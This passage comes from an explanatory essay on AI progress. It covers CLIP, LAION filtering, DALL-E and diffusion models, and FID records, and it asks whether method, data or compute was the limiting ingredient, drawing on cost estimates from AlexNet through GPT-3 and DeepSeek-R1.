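| Soup | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

3. It multiplies these similarities by a scale factor, here 10, and turns each row into probabilities with the same formula that attention uses for its weights. The soup's row becomes 12, 55 and 33 per cent, so CLIP wrongly favours the car's caption.
4. The penalty for each image is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right caption. It is 1.10 for the soup and 0.20 for the dog.
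5. The computer does the same with the columns, to match each caption to an image, and averages all the penalties.
6. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average. This raises the three similarities on the diagonal and lowers the other six.

OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so CLIP had to pick each image's caption from among 32,767 wrong ones. Matching suits noisy text because a caption does not have to describe its image fully. "Rex at the beach" doesn't contain the word "dog", but it fits the picture of the dog better than the other two captions do.

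Matching images to captions is also easier than writing captions. OpenAI first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. A simpler network that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as efficiently. Replacing that task with matching made learning another four times as efficient.

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible categories. It chose the right ImageNet category 76.2 per cent of the time without training on ImageNet's paid labels. A similar attempt in 2017 reached 11.5 per cent. Researchers had been training models on text near images since 1999, but Radford and colleagues note that CLIP's closest predecessors used only 100,000 to 200,000 images.

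### Cleaning the LAION data

LAION's software searched Common Crawl's archive for images with alt text, downloaded them, and discarded tiny files and very short descriptions. It then used OpenAI's published CLIP model to measure how well each image matched its text. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped pairs with a similarity below 0.3, a limit they chose by looking at examples. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) set the limit at 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages, which reduced 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. Of the three pairs above, this filtering would keep only the dog and its caption.

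One ordinary computer could download 100 million images in 20 hours, so it could download all of LAION-400M in less than four days.

The filter can be misled when the words of a caption also appear in the picture, as on a poster, because a network can then match the two by reading instead of recognising anything. *T-MARS* (2023) describes one remedy, which removes images containing any five consecutive characters of their caption. Stricter cleaning does not always help. The researchers who proposed that remedy also selected captions by complexity, which lowered accuracy.

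LAION's data also depended on OpenAI's. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how OpenAI's CLIP is used to select the image-text pairs, on which other groups then train open versions of CLIP. Versions trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to the original's performance. This suggests that OpenAI's private collection contained nothing irreplaceable, although the test was not fully independent because the original model had been used to select the training data.

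### DALL-E and diffusion models

In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues built DALL-E on the same principle as GPT-3. One network compresses an image into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possibilities. A 12-billion-parameter transformer predicts these 1,024 tokens in order from the caption, and another network turns the finished grid back into pixels. For most tests, DALL-E made 512 pictures per caption, and CLIP selected the one that best matched it.

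Diffusion models work differently. They learn to remove noise, the random speckle that spoils a picture:

1. The computer takes a training image and picks a step between 1 and 1,000, which determines how much noise to add.
2. It sets each pixel to √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise, where a is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last. With an original value of 0.6, noise of −0.5 and a = 0.64, the result is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.18.
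3. The network receives the noisy image, the step and, in a text-to-image model, the caption. It predicts the noise, and the penalty is the squared error. A correct prediction of −0.5 would let the computer recover the original 0.6.
4. To create a picture, the computer starts with pure noise. It removes a little of the noise the network predicts, usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches step 1.

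A technique called guidance makes the picture follow the caption more closely. The network predicts the noise once with the caption and once without it, and the computer exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without + s × (with − without)

If a model predicts 0.2 for a pixel without the caption and 0.3 with it, a guidance strength s of 3 gives 0.5. Stronger guidance makes the pictures match their captions more closely but vary less.

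Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed that the method could produce high-quality images, which to their knowledge no one had demonstrated before. The leading method at the time was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In May 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol reported in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* that diffusion had overtaken GANs on ImageNet.

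In December 2021, OpenAI applied diffusion to captioned web images in a system called *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). A competitive form of diffusion had existed for only about seven months by then.

### Working in a compressed space

Diffusion required a lot of computation because the network had to process every pixel at every step. Training the best models often took hundreds of GPU-days, and generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on one Nvidia A100 chip. Most of the information in a digital image is fine detail that people hardly notice.

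In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress images and another to restore them, and ran diffusion only on the compressed version. Shrinking each side by a factor of eight turns a 256-by-256 image into a 32-by-32 grid, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process. DALL-E's grid was the same size, but each cell held one of 8,192 fixed tokens, whereas a cell in latent diffusion can hold several continuous values.

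In a test of filling in missing parts of photographs, moderate compression made training and generation at least 2.7 times as fast and improved the results. Compressing each side of an image 32-fold discarded too much detail. The group trained a text-to-image model on LAION-400M. Later work on the same design produced Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

### The FID record

The usual measure of picture quality is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An image-recognition network called Inception-v3 turns each picture into a list of features. For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation d among real photographs, and m′ and d′ among generated pictures, the distance is

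(m − m′)² + (d − d′)²

If the real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on a single feature, and the generated ones have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the FID is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 0.5)², or 3.25. Lower scores are better, and the second term raises the score when the generated pictures are too alike. The full formula covers all the features and how they vary together.

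For the COCO test, a system typically generates images from 30,000 captions, and a computer compares the results with COCO's photographs. Systems trained on COCO have an advantage, so the table lists them separately.

| System | Date | Method | FID, trained on COCO | FID, not trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | November 2017 | GAN | 35.5 | |
| DM-GAN | April 2019 | GAN | 32.6 | |
| DF-GAN | August 2020 | GAN | 21.4 | |
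| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | GAN | 9.3 | |
| DALL-E | February 2021 | transformer | | about 28 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | GAN | 8.1 | 26.9 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | diffusion | | 12.2 |
| Latent diffusion | 2021–2022 | diffusion | | 12.6 |
| Google's Imagen | May 2022 | diffusion | | 7.3 |
| Google's Parti | June 2022 | transformer | 3.2 | 7.2 |

*From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) gives the scores for Parti. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (April 2022) scored worse than Imagen. A GAN was already generating images from captions in 2016, before FID existed.

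Whether the record contains a jump depends on which column of results is used. Among systems trained on COCO, XMC-GAN made the largest early jump. FID had been falling by about 5 points a year, and XMC-GAN cut it by 12 points in five months, putting it about two years ahead of trend. Its result came out shortly before the papers on CLIP and DALL-E. GLIDE did not beat XMC-GAN's score, and Imagen's score was less than a point better than LAFITE's.

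Among systems that had not trained on COCO, GLIDE was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. However, that trend is based on only nine months of progress and a rounded FID score for DALL-E. If DALL-E's exact score was 28.5, GLIDE was seven years ahead, and if it was 27.5, GLIDE was nearly twenty years ahead.

FID also misses much of what people care about. It compares two sets of pictures without using the captions, so shuffling the pictures among the captions would leave the score unchanged. Ramesh and colleagues calculated that DALL-E scored no better than the best earlier system, but people found its pictures more realistic than DF-GAN's 90 per cent of the time. DALL-E's score suffered partly because its compression lost fine detail. When all the images, including the real ones, were slightly blurred, DALL-E led by about 6 points. GLIDE had its best FID with a guidance strength of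 1.5, but people preferred the pictures it made at 3.

COCO is also a narrow test because it covers everyday scenes. A GAN trained on it could score well and still be unable to draw a tapir made of an accordion, as DALL-E did. The public success of 2022 is therefore better explained by a threshold than by a jump in FID. Systems became able to draw almost anything a user described, and to do it realistically enough that the pictures were worth having.

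Limited access made the change look more abrupt. OpenAI released only a small version of GLIDE, trained on filtered images. Many people first tried text-to-image generation with DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion, which followed four months later, so they saw more than a year of improvements at once.

### Data, method and compute

The comparison between GLIDE and DALL-E is the clearest evidence that method mattered. OpenAI trained both on the same 250 million image-caption pairs with about the same compute. People found GLIDE's pictures more realistic 87 per cent of the time and a better match for the caption 69 per cent of the time, even though CLIP had picked the best of DALL-E's attempts.

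Nichol and colleagues also compared the effects of guidance and model size by training a version of GLIDE with 300 million parameters instead of 3.5 billion. They converted people's preferences for realism into Elo points.

| Parameters | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | −132 | 28 |
| 3.5 billion | −24 | 133 |

Guidance added about 160 points to each model, while making the model nearly twelve times larger added about 105, so the small model with guidance beat the large one without it. Guidance requires a second prediction at every step but very little extra training. It also cut the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model from 23.3 to 12.6.

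Diffusion may have been less important than these comparisons suggest, since several methods could evidently reach similar quality given enough development. Parti predicts image tokens in order, as DALL-E did, and its FID was almost the same as Imagen's. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that a GAN with 166 million parameters performed about as well as a diffusion model with 675 million.

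Compute and method were partly interchangeable. Rombach and colleagues trained diffusion models on ImageNet with and without compression, using the same amount of compute for each on a single A100. The model that shrank each side of the image eightfold finished with an FID 38 points lower than the one that worked on pixels. The pixel model might have caught up with much longer training.

The value of more data is harder to isolate because Ramesh and colleagues increased model size and data together, going from models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and 3.3 million image-text pairs to 12 billion parameters and 250 million pairs. The low FID of GANs trained on COCO suggests that generating familiar scenes does not require hundreds of millions of pairs.

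Image generators probably need broader data to handle unusual requests. OpenAI trained two 300-million-parameter versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on a smaller, different dataset without people or violent objects. The second version was much worse at combining unfamiliar ideas, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It also drew a poorer recycling symbol, although OpenAI had not filtered out such symbols. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the smaller dataset was responsible, but the two datasets also differed in content.

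LAION's volunteers used 7.2 million captioned images, a small part of the available stock, to train a model with DALL-E's design on one gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The model produced recognisable pictures in several categories.

Captioned images supplied several methods in quick succession. DALL-E was trained on 250 million pairs, and ten months later GLIDE produced much better pictures after training on the same pairs. An overhang of data can therefore produce more than one advance, because each new method can learn something from the data that the last one missed. CLIP also gave later methods more data by picking out billions of usable pairs from collections that had been too noisy.

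## Which ingredient arrived last

Every advance in AI needs a method, data and compute. The limiting ingredient is whichever became available last, because the advance could not happen without it. For GLIDE's better pictures, that ingredient was the method rather than more captions.

The ingredient that arrives last sets the date of an advance, but it need not be the most important one. In the birdsong example, the student's idea came last, but most of the jump came from the compute and recordings that had already built up. If the student had thought of the same method in year 2, the laboratory would have had to wait until year 6 for affordable compute, which would then have been the limiting ingredient.

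An overhang requires the method to arrive last. If an advance follows soon after a dataset appears, little data can have accumulated, and the method already existed but lacked the data it needed. Comparing the ages of methods and datasets is therefore a rough test of how common data overhangs are.

### Wissner-Gross's six advances

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made this comparison in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, using six celebrated advances from 1994 to 2015.

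| Advance | Method | Age of method, years | Dataset | Age of dataset, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | hidden Markov model | 10 | spoken newspaper articles | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
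| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | a collection of over 50 games | 2 |

The methods behind the breakthroughs were 18.2 years old on average, and the datasets were 2.7 years old. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms behind breakthroughs have often been published but go unused until a good dataset is available. If so, prioritizing new datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

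If this is right, data overhangs are rare. Only Deep Blue's games had been available for more than four years. Published methods had accumulated instead, but they are not an overhang in the sense used here.

However, the two columns follow different dating rules. Wissner-Gross dated each method from its first publication, although he describes five of the six systems as using a "variant" of the old method. He dated each dataset from when it was compiled or last updated. Google's text counts as zero years old because Google gathered it in the year of its advance, regardless of how long the pages had been on the web. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM's copy was a year old. Dating them from Wikipedia's opening in 2001 would make them ten years old and raise the average for datasets to 4.2 years.

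Either the algorithm or the data could count as GPT-3's last ingredient, depending on how the data is dated. In 2020 the transformer was three years old and Common Crawl's archive was twelve, the reverse of the order Wissner-Gross found. But OpenAI used crawls from 2016 to 2019, so the text was only about a year old if dated by the latest crawl, as Wissner-Gross dated Watson's data.

He also chose the advances because they had succeeded, and identified the key dataset afterwards. Researchers regularly replace their datasets with larger ones, while a basic method keeps its name for decades. The dataset behind almost any result will therefore be newer than the method, even if a lack of data wasn't what delayed the result. A fairer survey would include datasets that led to nothing for years and old methods that still failed once good data arrived. Even among the successes, GoogLeNet is a doubtful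 example, because it cut AlexNet's error by more than half using the same training images, so new data doesn't explain the timing of that improvement.

Wissner-Gross's most serious omission is compute, which he mentions only in passing. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues set their record for reading handwritten digits with a training procedure from the 1980s and a dataset from the 1990s. Both of his columns would show large numbers for this result, but neither would include the limiting ingredient, a fast graphics card.

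### New data or newly usable data

The AI researcher Jack Morris made a stronger claim in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), tying each of four breakthroughs to a different source of data. Deep neural networks learned from ImageNet, and transformers from the web. Chatbots learned from people's ratings of their answers. Reasoning models learned from verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check a model's output. The underlying methods were much older. The usual penalty for wrong predictions goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the relevant form of reinforcement learning to 1992.

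Morris says each breakthrough was the first to use its source at scale. This is wrong for web text, because Google's word-count models had processed two trillion words of it by 2007. Compilers are also decades older than reasoning models. In both cases the source was old and a method made it newly useful, as happens in an overhang. Morris and Wissner-Gross both put data ahead of ideas, but the method arrived last in these two cases, whereas the data arrived last in Wissner-Gross's. Morris expects video to be the next source, once models become efficient enough or computers powerful enough to learn from it. YouTube already holds the video, so the limiting ingredient would be method or compute.

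Morris also argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would have found another way to learn from the web, perhaps with LSTMs, the older networks that Google used for translation. As evidence, he cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a different design until it matched a transformer trained on the same data, but that group already knew what result to aim for.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older design, and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as compute increased thirtyfold. Extending the curves, they estimated an advantage of 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and about 350-fold at those of 2023. An LSTM might eventually have learned what GPT-3 did, but needing more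 compute would have delayed it by years. The larger figures are uncertain because the LSTM experiments used less than a millionth of the compute to which the researchers extended the curves.

When a method's advantage grows with scale, it is harder to tell which ingredient was holding back an advance. The method can exist for years before anyone has enough compute to see that it is much better than its rivals. Researchers may then credit the method for an advance whose timing depended on the hardware.

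Paul Christiano has gone further than Morris with the idea that a lack of methods rarely holds up progress. In a 2018 remark that Steven Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Christiano thought it plausible that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match that year's best results within three years. If so, few overhangs would last longer than three years once people were seriously trying. But people do not always try, and although large graphics-card networks were possible in 2009, most vision researchers did not try them until AlexNet won.

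### A dataset small enough for a laptop

A dataset can also speed up the search for methods, as CIFAR-10 did. Its pictures came from TinyImages, the collection of 80 million unchecked images, so the pictures were available before the labels. Souza and colleagues report that Hinton and his students wanted reliable labels because the full collection was hard to use for recognising objects. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures in each of ten categories. That is enough to train a neural network but small enough that, as TinyImages co-creator Rob Fergus told the interviewers, "every student can run CIFAR-10 on their laptop".

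Souza and colleagues argue that labelled datasets became decisive once computing power stopped being the main bottleneck, around 2009. CIFAR-10 was valuable because experiments on it needed few resources, not because it had more examples than earlier collections.

In an analysis of 28,393 papers published between 2010 and 2022, those that used CIFAR-10 received more citations in early academic work and in patents, after adjusting for features such as the number of authors and datasets. This is good evidence that researchers relied on CIFAR-10, but not that neural networks would have succeeded much later without it. A popular benchmark attracts citations partly because researchers use it to compare their results.

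### How much algorithmic progress is better data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growing compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever compute does not explain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress made language models about 22,000 times as efficient with training compute from 2012 to 2023. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data.

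Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says their designs and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions produced for the purpose. Millidge adds that two companies that supply training data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. AI developers buy such data to order, so even if he is right, it is not the kind of accumulated stock an overhang requires.

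Gundlach and colleagues explained the gains differently. They could account for a 3,360-fold improvement. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text contributed 3.7. Together, these multiply to about 1,300, leaving a factor of 2.6 for everything else they counted. They judged that better data might add a factor of three at most, but left it out of the total because the estimate was so uncertain.

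The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and practice on exam questions does little to improve that. Millidge was thinking mainly of benchmark scores, which such practice can raise a great deal.

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat reached the same level on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Steven Byrnes tried to divide the credit for this saving. He guessed that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. These multiply to 600, which is roughly the observed saving, but many other combinations would give the same product.

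Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives data quality a smaller share, perhaps a factor of two to four. A later copy of GPT-2 matched the original on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens instead of about 100 billion. But OpenAI had probably trained the original on the same text many times, so some of the saving came from using data more sensibly. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

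Millidge proposed a better test, in which researchers would train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, using the same compute every time. Even this might not fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the recipe. Suppose the old recipe with the old data scored 20, changing either one raised the score to 25, and changing both raised it to 60. The newer data and the newer recipe would each add 5 points alone, and the other 30 would come only from using them together. A reader made a similar objection to Byrnes, pointing out that problems written for reinforcement learning are useless until someone invents a way to learn from them.

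Compute may matter more than new methods or datasets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that higher training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance differences at the frontier. Their result does not separate compute from the amount of data, because training on more text uses more compute. But it makes it unlikely that a secret method or dataset explains most of the leading companies' advantage.

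In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho thought that better data and methods that improve with scale were both important, though neither fully explained the numbers. He pointed out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that depend on scale. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel also favoured data, because lagging companies catch up quickly and can copy data from a rival's public model more easily than its training tricks. Catching up quickly is weaker evidence for data when the leader has published its method.

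### Reasoning models as a test

Reasoning models combined old methods and old verifiers with very recent language models. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek published much more about its training, so R1 is the better case to examine.

DeepSeek began with a base model, a network trained only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives its size as 671 billion parameters and its training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. The company then trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on problems that a computer could check, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. This stage used no human-written reasoning. As with coding agents, the computer rewarded successful attempts, and it also rewarded use of the required format. It then subtracted the average reward for all attempts at a problem from each attempt's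 reward. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Training made the attempts with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the correctness reward is zero for each one and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent, and to 0.16 per cent at a success rate of 0.01 per cent. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewards are especially scarce when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

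According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's base model was trained on web pages and e-books that contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. That reinforcement learning produced R1-Zero, which wrote some of the worked examples that DeepSeek used to train the final R1.

Researchers disagree about how much ability this training adds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier findings that base models catch up with their trained versions when allowed many attempts, and that base models already sometimes check their work and go back to correct it. These findings suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose solutions it could already find. But *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which training on simpler steps lets a model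 build chains of reasoning that its base model did not produce.

The difference between drawing out an existing ability and creating a new one may be smaller than it sounds. A model that gets each of ten steps right 30 per cent of the time will complete all ten about six times in a million attempts. At 80 per cent per step, it will succeed in 11 per cent of attempts. Someone who ran millions of attempts could say the ability was there from the start, while a user would see a new one. Either way, the training depends on skills the base model already has.

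Those base models are reusable products of compute and text that a company has already used, so they are not strictly a stock of hardware or data. Even if the definition included them, DeepSeek's would hardly qualify as an accumulated stock, because the company released it in December 2024, only a month before R1, and had built it for much the same purpose, to make a capable general model.

Which ingredient came last is harder to settle. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work once base models were good enough to earn rewards, which would mean that the base model, and the compute and text used to train it, came last. But he also credits new training techniques, and comparable base models existed before DeepSeek's. If one of those earlier models would have been good enough, the technique came last, and the model's owners did not know how to exploit what they had.

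Reasoning models also changed which data was scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality, and its coverage (the range of skills it demonstrates). The limited supply of good web text was a reason to expect slower progress in 2025, but reinforcement learning helped keep up the pace. Developers now pay to extract training data from knowledge that had already accumulated in people's heads and in finished programs. They pay experts to demonstrate their work, and they turn existing software into training problems.

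## Bigger budgets or cheaper resources

Training runs can grow because chips have become cheaper or because someone has decided to spend more on them. Both kinds of growth look the same on a graph of training compute, but only chips affordable on an ordinary budget count as an overhang.

### The budget test

Bigger budgets can be distinguished from cheaper resources by comparing the cost of the compute behind an advance with typical project spending in the field, both some years earlier and when the advance came. If the cost was already typical years earlier, groups could have afforded the chips but had not used them this way. If it had only just become typical, falling prices determined when the advance came, and no stock of unused compute had time to build up. If it was still far above typical when the advance came, a bigger budget made the advance possible.

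Chip prices fall too slowly to explain a training run that costs a hundred times as much as the usual run of two years before. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses a trend based on 470 graphics chips, in which the computing speed that a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same training run would have cost 1.8 times as much two years earlier and about four times as much five years earlier.

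### From AlexNet to GPT-3

The growth in training compute between any two systems is a product of three factors:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in efficiency of use

Compute per dollar is the maximum amount of arithmetic that a dollar's worth of hardware could do. Efficiency of use is the share of that maximum that training achieves.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first counts the operations needed to pass each of 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-adds per pass. This count is doubled because a multiply-add is two operations, then tripled to include adjusting the parameters. The second assumes that two GTX 580 cards ran at a third of their top speed for five and a half days. Both give about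 5 × 10^17 FLOP. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about 630,000 times as much.

Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for GPT-3's final run cost $700,000 at the trend price for graphics chips, or $1.1 million at the price of the chips OpenAI used. Both figures cover only the share of the chips' two-year working life that the run used. AlexNet's run cost about $10 at the 2012 trend price. Its two actual cards give a similar figure of $7.50 for the five-and-a-half-day run, if they also lasted two years and each cost $500, the top of the range that Steinkraus and colleagues gave for high-end cards in 2005.

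| | At trend prices | With the chips actually used |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of AlexNet's run | $10 | $7.50 |
| Cost of GPT-3's run | $700,000 | $1.1 million |
| Growth in spending | 72,000-fold | 147,000-fold |
| Growth in compute per dollar | 8.7-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Growth in efficiency of use | none (assumed) | none (assumed) |
| Growth in compute | 630,000-fold | 630,000-fold |

Because the factors multiply, they are best compared in doublings. Compute doubled about 19 times between AlexNet and GPT-3. Higher spending accounted for 16 or 17 of those doublings and cheaper hardware for two or three. A laboratory that kept to AlexNet's $10 budget would have had to wait until about 2060 to train GPT-3. Using the hardware more efficiently could not have contributed much, because AlexNet already ran its cards at about a third of their top speed, so the gain could be threefold at most.

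Comparing whole projects narrows the gap. Krizhevsky experimented for about a year, which would have used up roughly $500 of his two cards' value. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, was $4 million, which is still 8,000 times as much.

Higher spending accounts for nearly all of the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates GPT-2's training compute at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so GPT-3 used about 160 times as much. On the long-run trend, compute per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.4 in the fifteen months between them, so spending must have risen by a factor of more than 100. Estimates based on chip rental prices show a similar increase. GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* cites an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3,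 107 times as much.

### How long the growth could last

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled only about every two years, roughly as fast as chips improved. They thought specialised chips had helped since then, but attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

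Those two causes are hard to separate. From 2012 to 2014, few groups had the software to train on many GPUs, and most notable results used between one and eight. Over the next two years groups used 10 to 100, but splitting the training examples among still more chips brought diminishing returns. Methods such as very large batches made bigger runs worthwhile only around 2016. Some of the growth attributed to spending in the identity therefore depended on inventions. A rich laboratory in 2013 could have bought a thousand GPUs, but it would have had little use for most of them in training a single network.

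In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published in July 2018, Carey estimated how long anyone could afford the growth in compute used by the largest AI experiments. That compute was growing tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey took AlphaGo Zero, at a cost of about $10 million, as the starting point. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, would reach its limit in three and a half to four and a half years. The American government, spending 1 per cent of national income, would reach its limit in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend that to ten years.

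Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit had contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. Progress should then slow soon, with AI still at a disappointing level.

The slowdown in compute growth came earlier than Carey's limits. If the trend had held, the largest run of May 2020 would have used more than 500 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, but GPT-3 used only one and a half to two times as much. The largest companies were not close to running out of money. Garfinkel was right that the growth was fragile. But what a unit of compute contributes depends heavily on what people use it for, and GPT-3 did far more than AlphaGo Zero with a similar amount, which is evidence against the expected disappointment.

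Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used a larger collection of 123 systems to explain the break. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In late 2015, a few companies began training systems with 10 to 100 times the usual compute, starting with AlphaGo. Compute for these large systems doubled about every ten months, more slowly than for the rest. A single line through both groups runs from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017, so it shows faster growth than either group had over the longer run. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the split to a "drastic departure in funding". However, they had first picked out the large systems by eye, and they acknowledged that there might be only one trend, which had slowed.

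*AI and Compute* (2022), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, again predicted a slowdown, because training was expensive, chips were in limited supply and coordinating so many of them was difficult. Growth continued at a steadier rate. According to the hardware news site ServeTheHome, OpenAI said in 2024 that annual growth in training compute had dropped in 2018 from six- or sevenfold to about fourfold.

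Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.0 to 2.9, and projected a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027. GPT-4's final run used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The purchase price matters more for deciding who could have made an advance, since a group must either raise that money or rent the hardware from someone who has bought it. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $500 million to train by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with about $300 million if costs had followed the 2.4-fold trend.

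The identity also holds for current growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, while training costs grow 3.5-fold and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Growth in costs and in performance per dollar multiply to 5.2, so efficiency of use has contributed almost nothing, although the figures cover slightly different periods. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings in compute, a little less than between AlexNet and GPT-3.

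### AlphaGo Zero's compute and GPT-3's

According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov found in 2021 that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive system of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive system of 2017. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days (1.6 × 10^23 FLOP), makes the ratio about two. In 2017, before GPT-2 existed, DeepMind had therefore already paid for a training run with about half to two-thirds of GPT-3's compute.

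DeepMind's actual spending is uncertain. At the price Google charged the public for its chips, AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that it cost Google a tenth of that, about $3 million, or up to $10 million including experiments. Epoch AI's 2023 study, which applies the same price trend to every system, estimates $1.5 million for AlphaGo Zero and $700,000 for GPT-3. By these estimates, DeepMind spent about twice as much on AlphaGo Zero as OpenAI later spent on GPT-3, and no system exceeded AlphaGo Zero's cost for four years.

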